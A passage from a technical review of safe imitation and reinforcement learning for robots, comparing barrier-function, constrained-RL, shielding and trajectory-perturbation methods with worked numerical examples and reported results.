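averaged over the mixed set, where $x_0$ is a starting state. The first term is behaviour cloning. The weight $\alpha$ increases when the policy's actions have a higher predicted cost than the recorded ones, and decreases when they have a lower one.

Burnwal and colleagues begin with a limit on expected cost, but this limit does not affect the final training loss. The weight $\alpha$ depends on whether the policy is safer than the data, not on whether it meets a particular limit. Their theorem on task performance bounds the drop in reward using the policy's largest divergence from the recorded behaviour in any state, but training reduces only the average divergence.

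They tested OSIL on six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three with hazards to avoid. They report that it outperformed the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8 and was about as safe as a policy trained with the true rewards and costs. They scaled costs so that this policy scores zero, so a score of zero does not mean that no violations occurred. On one navigation task, OSIL's performance gradually declined as they reduced the non-preferred trajectories from 50 to 5, but it remained ahead of the other methods.

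Examples of unsafe behaviour make constraints easier to infer, but some ambiguity remains because each label applies to a whole trajectory. If every recording of a driver running a red light also showed rain, the cost model could learn to penalise rain. More varied recordings would separate the effect of rain from that of running the light.

### Fitting a barrier function to safe demonstrations

A learned barrier function can be used in a run-time filter for any controller, whereas the methods above produce policies. Learning one requires examples of unsafe states as well as safe ones. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020), Robey, Hu and colleagues create the unsafe examples by building a region around the expert's states, sampling states around its edge, and labelling these as unsafe. They then fit a function $h$ that is positive at the expert's states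 and negative at the edge samples.

Finitely many samples can support a claim about a whole region if they are dense enough and $h$ is smooth enough. Suppose every state in the region lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of a recorded state, $h$ is at least $\gamma$ at the recorded states, and $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then

$$h(x) \ge \gamma - L\epsilon$$

throughout the region, so $h$ is non-negative there if $L\epsilon \le \gamma$. The same reasoning extends the negative values from the edge samples to the whole layer around the region. It also extends the barrier inequality: if the expert's recorded action satisfies it with a margin at one state, the same action satisfies it at nearby states. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, point out that this treats a small ball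 around each demonstrated state as safe, and so assumes that the expert keeps a minimum distance from danger.

The two conditions are harder to satisfy together when the safe and unsafe samples are close, because $h$ must then be steeper, and a steeper $h$ requires denser data. Suppose the pole's demonstrations cover tilts up to 0.1 and the unsafe labels begin at 0.12. $h$ must then fall from $\gamma$ to $-\gamma$ over a distance of 0.02, which takes a slope of at least $100\gamma$. With that slope, the density condition requires a recorded state within 0.01 of every tilt in the region. In general, the largest allowed distance to a recorded state is half the gap between the safe and unsafe samples.

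If the conditions hold, the result is a valid safe set, but it can be much smaller than necessary. Here it ends at a tilt of 0.1 because the unsafe labels begin where the data end, although the expert could recover from any tilt below 0.75.

Later methods obtain the unsafe labels differently. ROCBF, a follow-up by Robey's group, treats the outermost demonstrated states as unsafe, which avoids extra sampling. iDBF, by Castañeda and colleagues, labels states as unsafe if they result from actions that the expert would be unlikely to choose. But an unlikely action near the centre of the safe set can be harmless, so some of these labels are wrong.

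### Using a reference controller to find the danger

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, apply the logic of the grid to barrier functions. They assume known dynamics and a known *reference controller*, which pursues the task without regard to safety. Where the expert departs from it, the likely reason is danger. Their faster version works as follows:

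1. Run the reference controller, but replace any action that would violate the current estimate of the constraint.
2. Train a constraint function to output 1 at the states these runs visit and $-1$ at the expert's states.
3. Repeat both steps for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Run the reference controller without corrections, label each state it visits with the constraint function, and train a barrier function on these labels.

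In the scalar example, suppose the reference controller is the weak controller from the repair example, $u = -0.1x$. The expert uses it as long as the next tilt stays within 0.75, and otherwise corrects just enough to stay within that limit. Starting from 0.5, the expert reaches 0.75 at the fifth step and stays there. The reference controller alone would reach 0.805 at that step, then 0.886 and 0.974. The expert never visits these states, so the learned constraint function marks them as unsafe.

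All three tilts are still in the constraint set, so the inferred boundary is the edge of the safe set rather than the edge of the constraint set. Yang and Sibai cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that, under certain conditions, an ideal version of the method recovers exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable in the worst case. These conditions require either an expert who chooses as randomly as the task and constraint allow, or demonstrations of several tasks with the same constraint.

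A set learned this way applies only to systems that move like the expert's. If another pole has a motor limited to 0.10, its largest safe set ends at a tilt of 0.5, so a boundary of 0.75 would be dangerous. The learned set can also be too small if the expert departs from the reference controller for reasons other than safety. For example, if the expert kept the tilt below 0.4 for comfort, the method would treat larger tilts as unsafe.

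Yang and Sibai tested the barrier functions as filters in four simulations. The comparison with true labels shows how much the inference costs.

| System | Collisions / success, ROCBF | Collisions / success, Yang and Sibai | Collisions / success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% / 9.8% | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0% / 95.0% | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
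| Simple car | 69.3% / 6.4% | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 75.0% / 0% | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% |

The method nearly matched the true labels on the pendulum and the car. On the quadrotor, which has six state variables, it had eleven times as many collisions. A slower version that retrains the barrier function every round reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3%.

These tests favoured the method because the experts were controllers with barrier functions. The point robot's expert, for instance, followed the same reference controller and departed from it only to stay safe. A human expert would be less consistent. Performance was also highly sensitive to the threshold that separates safe from unsafe outputs, which Yang and Sibai set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the system. For the point robot, the constraint function marked areas far from the obstacle as unsafe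 because the demonstrations were concentrated near the obstacle.

### A barrier function as the discriminator

Vishwakarma and colleagues learn a barrier function without a reference controller, recorded actions or safety labels. They start from adversarial imitation, as in GAIL. In their method, the discriminator consists of a barrier function $h$ and scores each move from a state $x$ to the next state $x'$:

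$$D_h(x,x') = h(x') - h(x) + \alpha(h(x)).$$

This is the margin by which the move satisfies a discrete barrier inequality. With $\alpha(h) = h/2$, a move from $h = 0.4$ to $h = 0.3$ scores 0.1 and is acceptable, while a move from 0.4 to 0.1 scores $-0.1$ and is not. Training raises the scores of the expert's moves and lowers the scores of the learner's. It also pushes $h$ above zero at the expert's states and below zero at the learner's. The learner is then trained to make moves with high scores.

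The discriminator therefore receives no information about which moves were dangerous. As Vishwakarma and colleagues state, it treats everything the expert did as safe and everything the learner did as unsafe. Training lowers $h$ for a harmless detour by the learner just as it does for a crash. As the learner improves, it visits more of the expert's states, so training pushes $h$ both up and down at those states. As with the barrier functions learned for shielding, nothing ensures that an acceptable action exists wherever $h$ is positive.

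It can still steer a robot away from obstacles that the expert never encountered. During training in simulation, the learner meets walls in random positions, and its experience there counts as unsafe. In a test with a new wall, none of the three versions of the method collided. Among the standard methods, ordinary GAIL collided in 20.5% of runs, MPAIL, which plans its actions with a model, in 12.3%, and a third method in none. The learner still collides while it trains, so such training belongs in simulation.

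Vishwakarma and colleagues then tested the controllers on a real wheeled robot, with five trials in each of four obstacle arrangements:

| Controller | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier discriminator | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier discriminator | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With GAIL, the barrier discriminator prevented collisions, but the robot almost never reached its goal. The planner did much better, and its result is more useful. As in the repair experiments, 20 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

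### Safe sets from successful runs

If a run reaches its goal safely, every state along the way was recoverable, because the rest of the run is a working plan from that state. *Learning MPC*, which Ugo Rosolia and Francesco Borrelli developed for tasks that a robot repeats, builds its safe set from such runs. The controller stores every state from the successful runs, with the cost of finishing from it, and each of its short plans must end in a stored state. As with other MPC plans that end in a known safe set, a valid plan then remains available at every step, provided the model is exact and there are no disturbances. The total cost also never increases from one run to the next.

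The safe set can grow with experience. Suppose successful runs of the pole cover all tilts up to 0.5. A three-step plan with full correction can reach this range from any tilt up to 0.605. If the next run starts there and succeeds, the set extends to 0.605. Further runs can extend it to 0.666 and then 0.702, approaching the true limit of 0.75. Unlike a region drawn around fixed demonstrations, this set expands, and the system never has to leave it without a plan for returning.

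For linear systems with convex constraints, the controller's safe set can also include every state between the stored ones, because a weighted average of two safe trajectories is also safe. This fails around an obstacle, where successful runs may pass on both sides and their average may hit it. Disturbances also weaken the argument, since a successful run in changing wind shows only that recovery was possible in that wind, not in stronger wind.

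*LS3* (2021), by Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, extends the idea to camera images. It learns a world model like those behind latent safety filters, and a network $f$ estimates how close each latent state $z$ is to those from successful runs, using

$$f(z_k) = \max\{\,\mathbf{1}(z_k),\ \gamma f(z_{k+1})\,\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}(z_k)$ is 1 for a state from a successful run and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state two steps before such a state scores 0.81. Plans must end where $f$ is high enough. A separate network, trained with examples of violations, checks the states along the way.

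Learning MPC stores states from which a way to finish the task is known, whereas a high score in LS3 is only a prediction that such a way exists from that state.

### Where will the copied controller succeed?

Ahmed and colleagues also build a set from successful demonstrations, but they want it to contain the states from which a copied controller can do its task. Their filter keeps a robot arm where its camera can see the goal and the view looks familiar. They construct this region with a form of trajectory perturbation, although they use the perturbed states to map the controller's competence instead of retraining it:

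1. Take recorded arm positions, shift them around the goal, and rotate the gripper slightly.
2. Discard positions that are too near the table, too near or far from the goal, or too far from the gripper's usual downward orientation.
3. Calculate where the goal would appear in the camera image from each remaining position.
4. Build a three-dimensional model of the scene from the demonstration images, and render the view from each position.
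5. Compare the controller's internal features for that view with its features for the demonstrations.

The visibility score is highest when the goal appears in the centre of the image. If $(a,b)$ is the goal's position in the image, $(a_0,b_0)$ the centre and $\sigma$ a width, the score is

$$\text{FOV} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-a_0)^2+(b-b_0)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

or 0 if the goal is outside the image. The recognition score is

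$$\text{RECOG} = e^{-D^2/2},$$

where $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the view's 512 features and the average of the demonstrations. This distance measures each deviation relative to how much the demonstrations vary in that direction. The function $h$ is the product of the two scores.

Both formulas have problems as printed. Neither score can be negative, so $h$ can't be either, and the set defined by $h \ge 0$ contains every candidate position. Subtracting a minimum acceptable score would fix this. The recognition score is also far below 1 for familiar views, although the paper claims it is near 1. The average of $D^2$ over the demonstrations equals the number of features, 512, and a view at that distance would score $e^{-256}$, or about $10^{-111}$. The software may rescale the distance.

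### The sign of the recovery constraint

At run time, a quadratic programme looks for the command $u$ nearest to the copied controller's that also satisfies a constraint. Ahmed and colleagues print this constraint, both in the text and in the algorithm, as

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot u \le \alpha h(x).$$

For an arm whose velocity the controller sets directly, the standard barrier inequality is instead

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot u \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

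Suppose $h = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$. The standard inequality lets $h$ fall by at most 0.1 per second. The printed inequality lets $h$ fall at any speed but rise by at most 0.1 per second. At the edge, where $h = 0$, it would let the arm leave the set and prevent it from moving inwards. This contradicts the paper's earlier condition, which requires $h$ to increase at the edge. Defining $h$ with the opposite sign would not fix the error, because the right side would then have to be $-\alpha h$. The good test results suggest that the error is in the paper and not in the software.

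### Staying inside is not the same as succeeding

With the correct sign and a suitable $h$, the filter could keep the arm in the set. Ahmed and colleagues go further and define an execution guarantee, under which an arm that stays in the set forever eventually reaches the goal. They do not prove this, but argue that views inside the set are familiar and then state that the controller's trajectories will reach the goal. An arm could have a clear view of the goal and still not move, like the filtered pole that stayed at 0.75. Nagumo's condition, which they use, concerns only whether a system can remain in a set.

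Ahmed and colleagues also give a weaker definition, under which the controller achieves its highest attainable success rate from inside the set. They estimate that rate from runs without the filter, but the filter often raised success well above the estimate. In a simulated lifting task without clutter, one controller succeeded in 91–93% of runs without the filter and 100% with it. The unfiltered rate was therefore not the highest attainable, and they give no other way to determine the highest rate.

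The experiments do support the filter as a practical aid. In real-arm tests without clutter, where the researchers changed the starting position, pushed the arm during the task and added unfamiliar objects, the filter raised success from 42% to 84% for one controller and from 45% to 83% for the other. In the simulated task with clutter, it raised the first controller's success from about 50% to 78–80%, although the paper's text gives rates above 86% for both controllers. Some runs still failed with the filter, and if the arm stayed in the set during any of them, the stronger guarantee is false for that set.

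## What does safe reinforcement learning offer that imitation does not?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller on the consequences of its own actions. The controller acts, receives a number (the *reward*) that rates each step, and gradually changes to increase its reward. It can therefore learn what to do in states that no expert visited, but it often learns that an action is unsafe by taking it.

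In the scalar example, the copy trained on tilts up to 0.1 applies a constant correction of 0.07 at larger tilts, so the pole falls at step 9 after the gust to 0.5. Any other constant $c$ would give the same imitation loss. The pole falls at step 10 if $c = 0.08$ and at step 14 if $c = 0.09$, and it returns upright if $c$ is above 0.10. If each step before the pole falls earns a reward of 1, a controller that tries slightly different corrections earns more with the stronger ones, so it can learn a recovery that the expert never showed. But the pole falls in every trial with $c$ below 0.10.

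### A budget for violations

*Safe reinforcement learning* usually combines the reward with a limit on expected violations. In a constrained Markov decision process, the controller has to earn as much reward as possible within that limit, or budget, $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k r(x_k,u_k)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k c(x_k,u_k)\Big] \le d .$$

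Here $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

Suppose each violation has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1 per episode, without discounting. The controller may then violate the constraint in one of every ten episodes for as long as it operates. A fleet of robots that completes 1,000 episodes a day could have 100 collisions daily and still be within budget.

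Discounting loosens the limit further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 100 counts as only 0.37, so violations at that step could occur in 27% of episodes without exceeding the limit.

### Putting a price on violations

A *Lagrangian* method turns the budget into a price, much as primal-dual methods do in constrained imitation. It trains the controller to maximise $J_R - \lambda J_C$, where $J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ the expected cost and $\lambda$ the multiplier, which it adjusts according to the measured cost:

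$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose a delivery robot's reward equals its speed $v$, which can be at most 3 metres per second, and it averages $v^2/10$ collisions per episode. With a budget of 0.1 collisions per episode, the best allowed speed is 1. For a given $\lambda$, the robot does best at a speed of $5/\lambda$ or 3, whichever is lower. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and $\eta = 5$, the robot first learns to drive at 3 and averages 0.9 collisions per episode. After the next three adjustments to $\lambda$, the average falls to 0.156, 0.136 and 0.126. The collision rate approaches 0.1 from above, so the robot exceeds its budget throughout training.

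Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, note that methods that adjust a constraint multiplier during training guarantee only that the controller meets the constraint once training has converged. A high initial multiplier would make the robot start slowly and meet the constraint, but in their experiments it could greatly reduce the reward. It also may not be enough, because the multiplier can fall before the robot learns a new and more dangerous skill. A simulated four-legged robot roughly met its constraint until it learned to run, when its constraint cost rose sharply.

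### Staying near the budget during training

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method Achiam and colleagues propose, aims to keep every intermediate controller close to its budget. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current controller $\pi_k$ and record its rewards and costs.
2. Predict how a changed controller $\pi$ would affect both, assuming that it visits the same states as $\pi_k$.
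3. Choose the change with the highest predicted reward, subject to

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_k,\;u\sim\pi}\big[A_C(x,u)\big] \le d, \qquad D_{KL}(\pi,\pi_k) \le \delta .$$

4. Shrink the change if the estimates from the recorded data still violate a limit.

The quantity $A_C(x,u)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $u$ instead of following $\pi_k$. The second limit, on the average divergence between the two controllers, keeps the assumption in step 2 roughly correct. If no change within this limit meets the budget, the algorithm takes a step that only reduces the cost.

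If the exact update in step 3 has a solution, the new controller's expected cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average value of $A_C$, ignoring its sign, for the new controller's actions in any one state. This allowance can be very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, it is 140, but a controller that violated the rules at every step would have a discounted cost of only 100. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 would require a $\delta$ of about $5\times10^{-9}$, which would make training extremely slow. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably never exceeds the budget, but they do not use it because its steps would be too small in practice.

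CPO performs much better than its bound suggests. In the tests, simulated robots had to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower region, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in all the tests, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or became too cautious before it settled. A fixed penalty was harder to tune. The four-legged robot incurred enormous costs with a penalty weight of 1 and earned no reward with a weight of 5.

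In most of these tests, Achiam and colleagues tightened the constraint by adding a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. This almost made up for the algorithm's approximation errors. But CPO still limits only the average cost, and that average tends to reach the limit.

### Restricting every action

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, instead check each action, both during training and afterwards. Their *shield* enforces rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Such a rule can forbid a state, but it can also require that an open valve stays open for at least three seconds. Engineers compute the shield before training:

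1. Build a simplified model with finitely many states that allows for everything the real system could do.
2. Treat the problem as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation, and find all states from which the controller can always prevent one.
3. Allow only actions that are certain to keep the system within those states.

A shield can act before the controller chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice.

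The states found in step 2 form a safe set, and a coarse model makes it smaller. Suppose the model of the pole only distinguishes tilts in steps of 0.1. Full correction moves a tilt between 0.7 and 0.8 to somewhere between 0.69 and 0.81, and the model counts anything above 0.8 as lost. The shield therefore keeps the pole below 0.7 instead of 0.75. At a tilt just above 0.6, it accepts only corrections of 0.14 or more, because the model does not distinguish that tilt from one of 0.7. The real pole would be safe at that tilt even if the motor did nothing.

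The safety layer in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) corrects the controller's actions during training. In one task, a simulated spaceship flies through a corridor. At first the layer had to steer the ship away from the walls, but it intervened less often as the controller learned to avoid them itself.

A third approach enlarges the safe set as the controller learns. The method in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) starts from a controller known to be safe and a region from which that controller returns the system to its target. It collects data only inside this region, then uses the data to improve the controller and certify a larger region.

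Suppose an engineer knows only that the pole's tilt grows by a factor between 1.1 and 1.3 per step. At the worst-case factor of 1.3, the motor can hold a tilt of at most $0.15/0.3 = 0.5$, so experiments have to stay below that. If they show that the factor is at most 1.22, the limit rises to $0.15/0.22 \approx 0.68$. The controller can then explore larger tilts without risking a fall, provided the original range was correct.

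### Why the shield has to stay

A controller trained behind a shield may never learn to act safely without it, because action aliasing affects shields as well as projection layers. At a tilt of 0.75, an exact shield applies full correction whatever the controller proposes, so a safe proposal earns no more reward than an unsafe one. If an engineer removes the shield after training, the pole can fall the first time it reaches that tilt. A shield that offers a list of safe actions causes a similar problem, because training never includes the actions missing from the list.

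The spaceship example shows that a controller can learn some safe behaviour behind a correction layer. But it still needs some corrections, though fewer, so the layer has to stay, as Cao and Borrelli note.

### Starting from demonstrations

An untrained controller makes many mistakes before it receives any reward. If the pole starts at a tilt of 0.1 and the controller does nothing, the tilt leaves the safe set at step 12. A controller trained to imitate the expert brings the pole upright from the same tilt on its first attempt, so reinforcement learning can start from a controller that already works near the demonstrations.

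Demonstrations can also supply the safe starting controller that both CPO's exact update and the certified-region method require. But a controller that imitates a safe expert may still exceed the budget, so it does not automatically qualify.

One way to combine the two kinds of learning is to maximise

$$J_R(\theta) - w\,J(\theta),$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward, $J$ the imitation loss and $w$ a weight. For the pole, the imitation loss determines the controller's actions up to a tilt of 0.1, and the reward determines the correction beyond it. On a real road, the demonstrations show many habits of good driving that would be hard to write as a reward, and a simple penalty for crashing applies even where the demonstrations have little to show.

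In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers reported an early large-scale test of combining imitation with reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They trained a controller on more than 100,000 miles of human city driving, using simple rewards for the reinforcement learning, and grouped test situations by collision risk. Imitation alone performed well in easy situations that the data covered thoroughly. In the most difficult situations, adding reinforcement learning reduced failures by over 38%.

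### SafeVLA

More recent research applies the same combination to *vision-language-action models*, networks that take camera images and an instruction in words and output a robot's actions. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with such a model, trained by imitation in simulation, and improves it with a Lagrangian method.

They built simulated homes that make accidents likely. The hazards include narrow corners, obstacles that have moved out of the camera's view, fragile objects close together, items balanced on an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. Each violation adds 1 to the cost. The robot has to find an object, pick one up, or do both in sequence ("fetch"). The table gives the success rate and the average cost per episode.

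| Training | Find an object | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning for the task alone | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| The same with safety costs subtracted from the reward | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

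Reinforcement learning for the task alone made the robot much better at fetching but tripled its violations. SafeVLA was both safer and more successful. The paper's headline 83.58% reduction in cost is relative to this task-only training. SafeVLA's combined cost across the three tasks was about 73% lower than that of the imitation-trained model it started from.

The training environment mattered as well as the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in single rooms without the special hazards, where it could not learn to avoid them, its cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and its success rate fell to 64.5%.

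SafeVLA's training limited safety violations to 20% of the level that task-only training reached. For finding objects, the limit was about 2.3 violations per episode, so SafeVLA met it while still averaging almost two. *VLSA* (2025) objects that such training treats safety as a soft objective and proposes a run-time barrier filter to enforce it explicitly.

A low cost can also mean that the robot does very little. On tasks that were practically impossible, SafeVLA averaged 2.2 violations, compared with 14.6 for an imitation-trained model and 71.7 for task-only reinforcement learning. But Zhang and colleagues observe that its robot often stopped after a limited search. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests methods for choosing safer actions on SafeVLA's trained models, therefore reports task completion and episode length alongside cost.

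### Penalising only where danger is near

As in constrained imitation, a single multiplier cannot suit every state. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, instead decide for each situation whether the controller should learn to be safer or to do the task better. Despite its name, their method uses no shield after training. It has these steps:

1. A separate vision-language model rates the danger in each image by answering questions such as how near the closest obstacle is. A statistical fit to one "safe" or "unsafe" label per episode turns the ratings into a margin $l$, which is positive when the image looks safe.
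2. A network $Q$ learns from recorded runs to predict whether the robot can still avoid danger after action $u$:

$$Q(o,u) = (1-\gamma)\,l(o) + \gamma\,\min\{\,l(o),\ \max_{u'} Q(o',u')\,\},$$

where $o$ is the current observation and $o'$ the next one.
3. If $Q$ is above a small threshold, training improves only the task reward. Otherwise it ignores the reward and changes the action to raise $Q$.

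The equation in step 2 is the same as the one for the reachability value function, except for the discount. The network only approximates the solution to this equation, so the method does not prove safety.

Tayal and Nambi count a run as successful only if it includes no violation:

| Simulated task | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car among obstacles | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
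| Wheeled robot in a cluttered room | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Navigation in SafeVLA's homes | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Fetching in SafeVLA's homes | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

The paper reports an average cost reduction of 57%, but the reductions in this table average 47%. SafeVLA's success rate on fetching was 64% when runs with violations could count as successes, and 34% under the stricter definition, which excludes them. If the test episodes were comparable, nearly half of its successful runs included a violation.

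To test the decision in step 3, Tayal and Nambi used the same network $Q$ as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty for the wheeled robot. Success fell from 54% to 33%, and the cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8. The benefit of the danger ratings was less clear. Replacing them with a plain collision signal lowered the cost to 2.8 for the wheeled robot and 1.2 for the arm, but both robots succeeded less often.

### Practising in a learned simulator

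*SafeDojo* (2026) moves the trial and error into a world model that predicts video. Its designers first train a robot-arm controller on collision-free demonstrations, then improve it as follows:

1. Train the world model on simulated recordings, half of which contain collisions.
2. From the same starting image, let the controller propose 16 sequences of actions, and predict the resulting video for each.
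3. Use one network to rate progress on the task and another to estimate the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step.
4. Make the sequences with above-average reward more likely and those with above-average cost less likely, with a Lagrangian multiplier to balance the two.

The cost of a sequence is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. After training, this average was 0.10, below the budget of 0.2. The paper acknowledges that this does not show that the robot meets its constraint in use.

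The main test placed obstacles close to the object the arm had to handle.

| Method | Success | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of collision-free demonstrations | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| The barrier filter from *VLSA* | 32.4% | 28.5% |
| Reinforcement learning for the task alone | 54.1% | 39.9% |
| SafeVLA's method | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| World model with a task reward only | 60.6% | 44.9% |
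| *SafeDojo* | 64.5% | 53.3% |

A controller learned from collision-free demonstrations still collided in a quarter of its successful runs. The filter made these collisions rarer but also prevented many runs from succeeding.

The world model with only a task reward did about as well as SafeVLA's method. A collision in these tasks often blocks the arm or knocks the target away, so a reward for success already discourages some collisions. A robot that can still finish its task after knocking over a vase would need a separate cost for collisions.

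*SafeDojo* and SafeVLA's method had nearly equal rates of collision-free success (49.6% and 49.5%) when obstacles were in new positions, farther from the target but in the arm's path. On a real robot, *SafeDojo* completed 70% of runs without a collision across five tasks, though the number of trials was small. Adapting the controller to this robot used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no recordings of real collisions.

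### What replaces the expert

Once it has a starting controller, reinforcement learning no longer needs an expert to label new states or recover from disturbances. It can also do better than the expert, but it needs a reward function, a cost function and a lot of training. SafeVLA trained for 15 to 25 million steps. At one step per second, 15 million steps would take a real robot 174 days of continuous operation, with many violations early on. Engineers therefore train in simulation, and the results may not carry over to a real robot. Zhang and colleagues did run a pick-up controller on a real robot, but they first converted the camera images into estimated object positions, and they report no success rate.

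A simulator registers every collision, so it also provides the cost signal, which a real kitchen does not. The danger ratings in *ShieldVLA* and the contact predictor in *SafeDojo* are meant to replace that signal, but each can miss a hazard. Tayal and Nambi add that their method needs enough experience close to danger, which is hard to collect when unsafe events are very rare. They have not yet tested it on a physical robot. If nobody can specify the cost, engineers can try to infer it from demonstrations, but they then depend on an expert again.

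Reinforcement learning also does not directly train the controller to avoid a hazard that is missing from both the reward and the cost, even one that every human demonstrator would avoid without being told.

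## How does perturbing trajectories compare with the other approaches?

Perturbing the expert produces a learned controller that runs on its own, while a safety filter needs the robot's state and a model of its dynamics at every step. Ciftci and colleagues compared the two approaches directly when they tested SAFE-GIL, which pushes the expert towards failure while demonstrations are being recorded.

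### An aircraft that steers by camera

In the flight simulator X-Plane, an aircraft had to taxi 200 metres along a runway 20 metres wide at 5 metres per second. The expert was a simple feedback controller that used the aircraft's exact position and heading to steer it towards the centreline. The copy received only images from a camera on the right wing. Ciftci and colleagues trained each kind of copy from five random initialisations and ran it from 16 random starting states. They measured the *excursion rate*, the share of runs in which the aircraft left the runway.

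Controllers trained with SAFE-GIL left the runway much less often than those trained with ordinary behaviour cloning. The disturbances had pushed the expert towards the runway's edges during the demonstrations, so the training data included examples of steering back.

The researchers then added a reachability filter to the cloned copy and supplied the filter's state in three ways:

- With the exact state, the filter kept the aircraft on the runway.
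- With a state that a network estimated from camera images, after training on images from the demonstrations, the excursion rate was about the same as without a filter.
- With an estimator trained on 10,000 images from all over the state space, the excursion rate was only slightly lower than without a filter. Estimation errors made the filter intervene too little and too late.

The filter with the exact state was safer than SAFE-GIL, whose copies still left the runway in 11% of runs at the largest disturbance bound tested. But the filtered aircraft stayed near the edge and did not return to the centreline, because the cloned copy had never learned to recover and the filter intervened only when the aircraft was about to leave the safe set. The pole that stays at a tilt of 0.75 under a filter has the same problem. SAFE-GIL's copy turned back much earlier and returned to the centreline.

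The size of the disturbance made a large difference:

| Maximum disturbance, as a share of the steering limit | Excursion rate | Mean squared distance from the centreline (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 12.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 14.1 |

The distances cover only runs that stayed on the runway. They correspond to typical deviations of 3.1 to 3.8 metres, so the safer copies steered somewhat less accurately. Raising the bound from 0.1 to 0.3 barely improved safety, but raising it to 0.5 prevented most of the excursions. Ciftci and colleagues' general recommendation of 20–30% would have been a poor choice here.

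### A quadrotor among obstacles

The second comparison used a real quadrotor, a Crazyflie 2.1, which a person flew with a game controller. The copy learned from five demonstrations in two obstacle layouts. Its inputs were the drone's estimated position and velocity and a row of eight depth measurements. Ciftci and colleagues flew each copy five times per layout. They tested the filtered copy only in the two training layouts, and the others in two new layouts as well.

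| Obstacles in the two rows | In the training data? | Collisions, cloned copy | Collisions, cloned copy with filter | Collisions, SAFE-GIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One and one | Yes | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Two and two | Yes | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Two and three | No | 60% | not tested | 0% |
| Two and two, rows closer together | No | 80% | not tested | 0% |

In the filter's model, the drone reaches a commanded roll or pitch angle instantly. The real drone takes time to tilt, so a correction that would have been early enough in the model came too late. The researchers simulated one of the failed flights from the moment the filter intervened, this time without the delay, and the drone avoided the obstacle and completed the task.

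A one-step delay has the same effect in the scalar example. After the gust to 0.5, the filter first intervenes at a tilt of 0.723. If the motor applies the copy's previous action of $-0.07$ for one more step, the tilt reaches 0.798, and no later correction can save the pole.

SAFE-GIL used the same simplified model, but only to choose which direction to push the drone. The person's corrections were commands to the real drone, so they already accounted for the delay. An inaccurate model can make SAFE-GIL's disturbances less useful without making the recorded actions wrong, whereas a filter acts directly on the model's predictions.

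Five flights without a collision on one layout show only, with 95% confidence, that the true collision rate there is below 45%. Over all four layouts, the cloned copy crashed in 11 of 20 flights and SAFE-GIL's copy in none, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 0.01% of the time. At the same confidence level, the true collision rate of SAFE-GIL's copy could still be as high as 14%.

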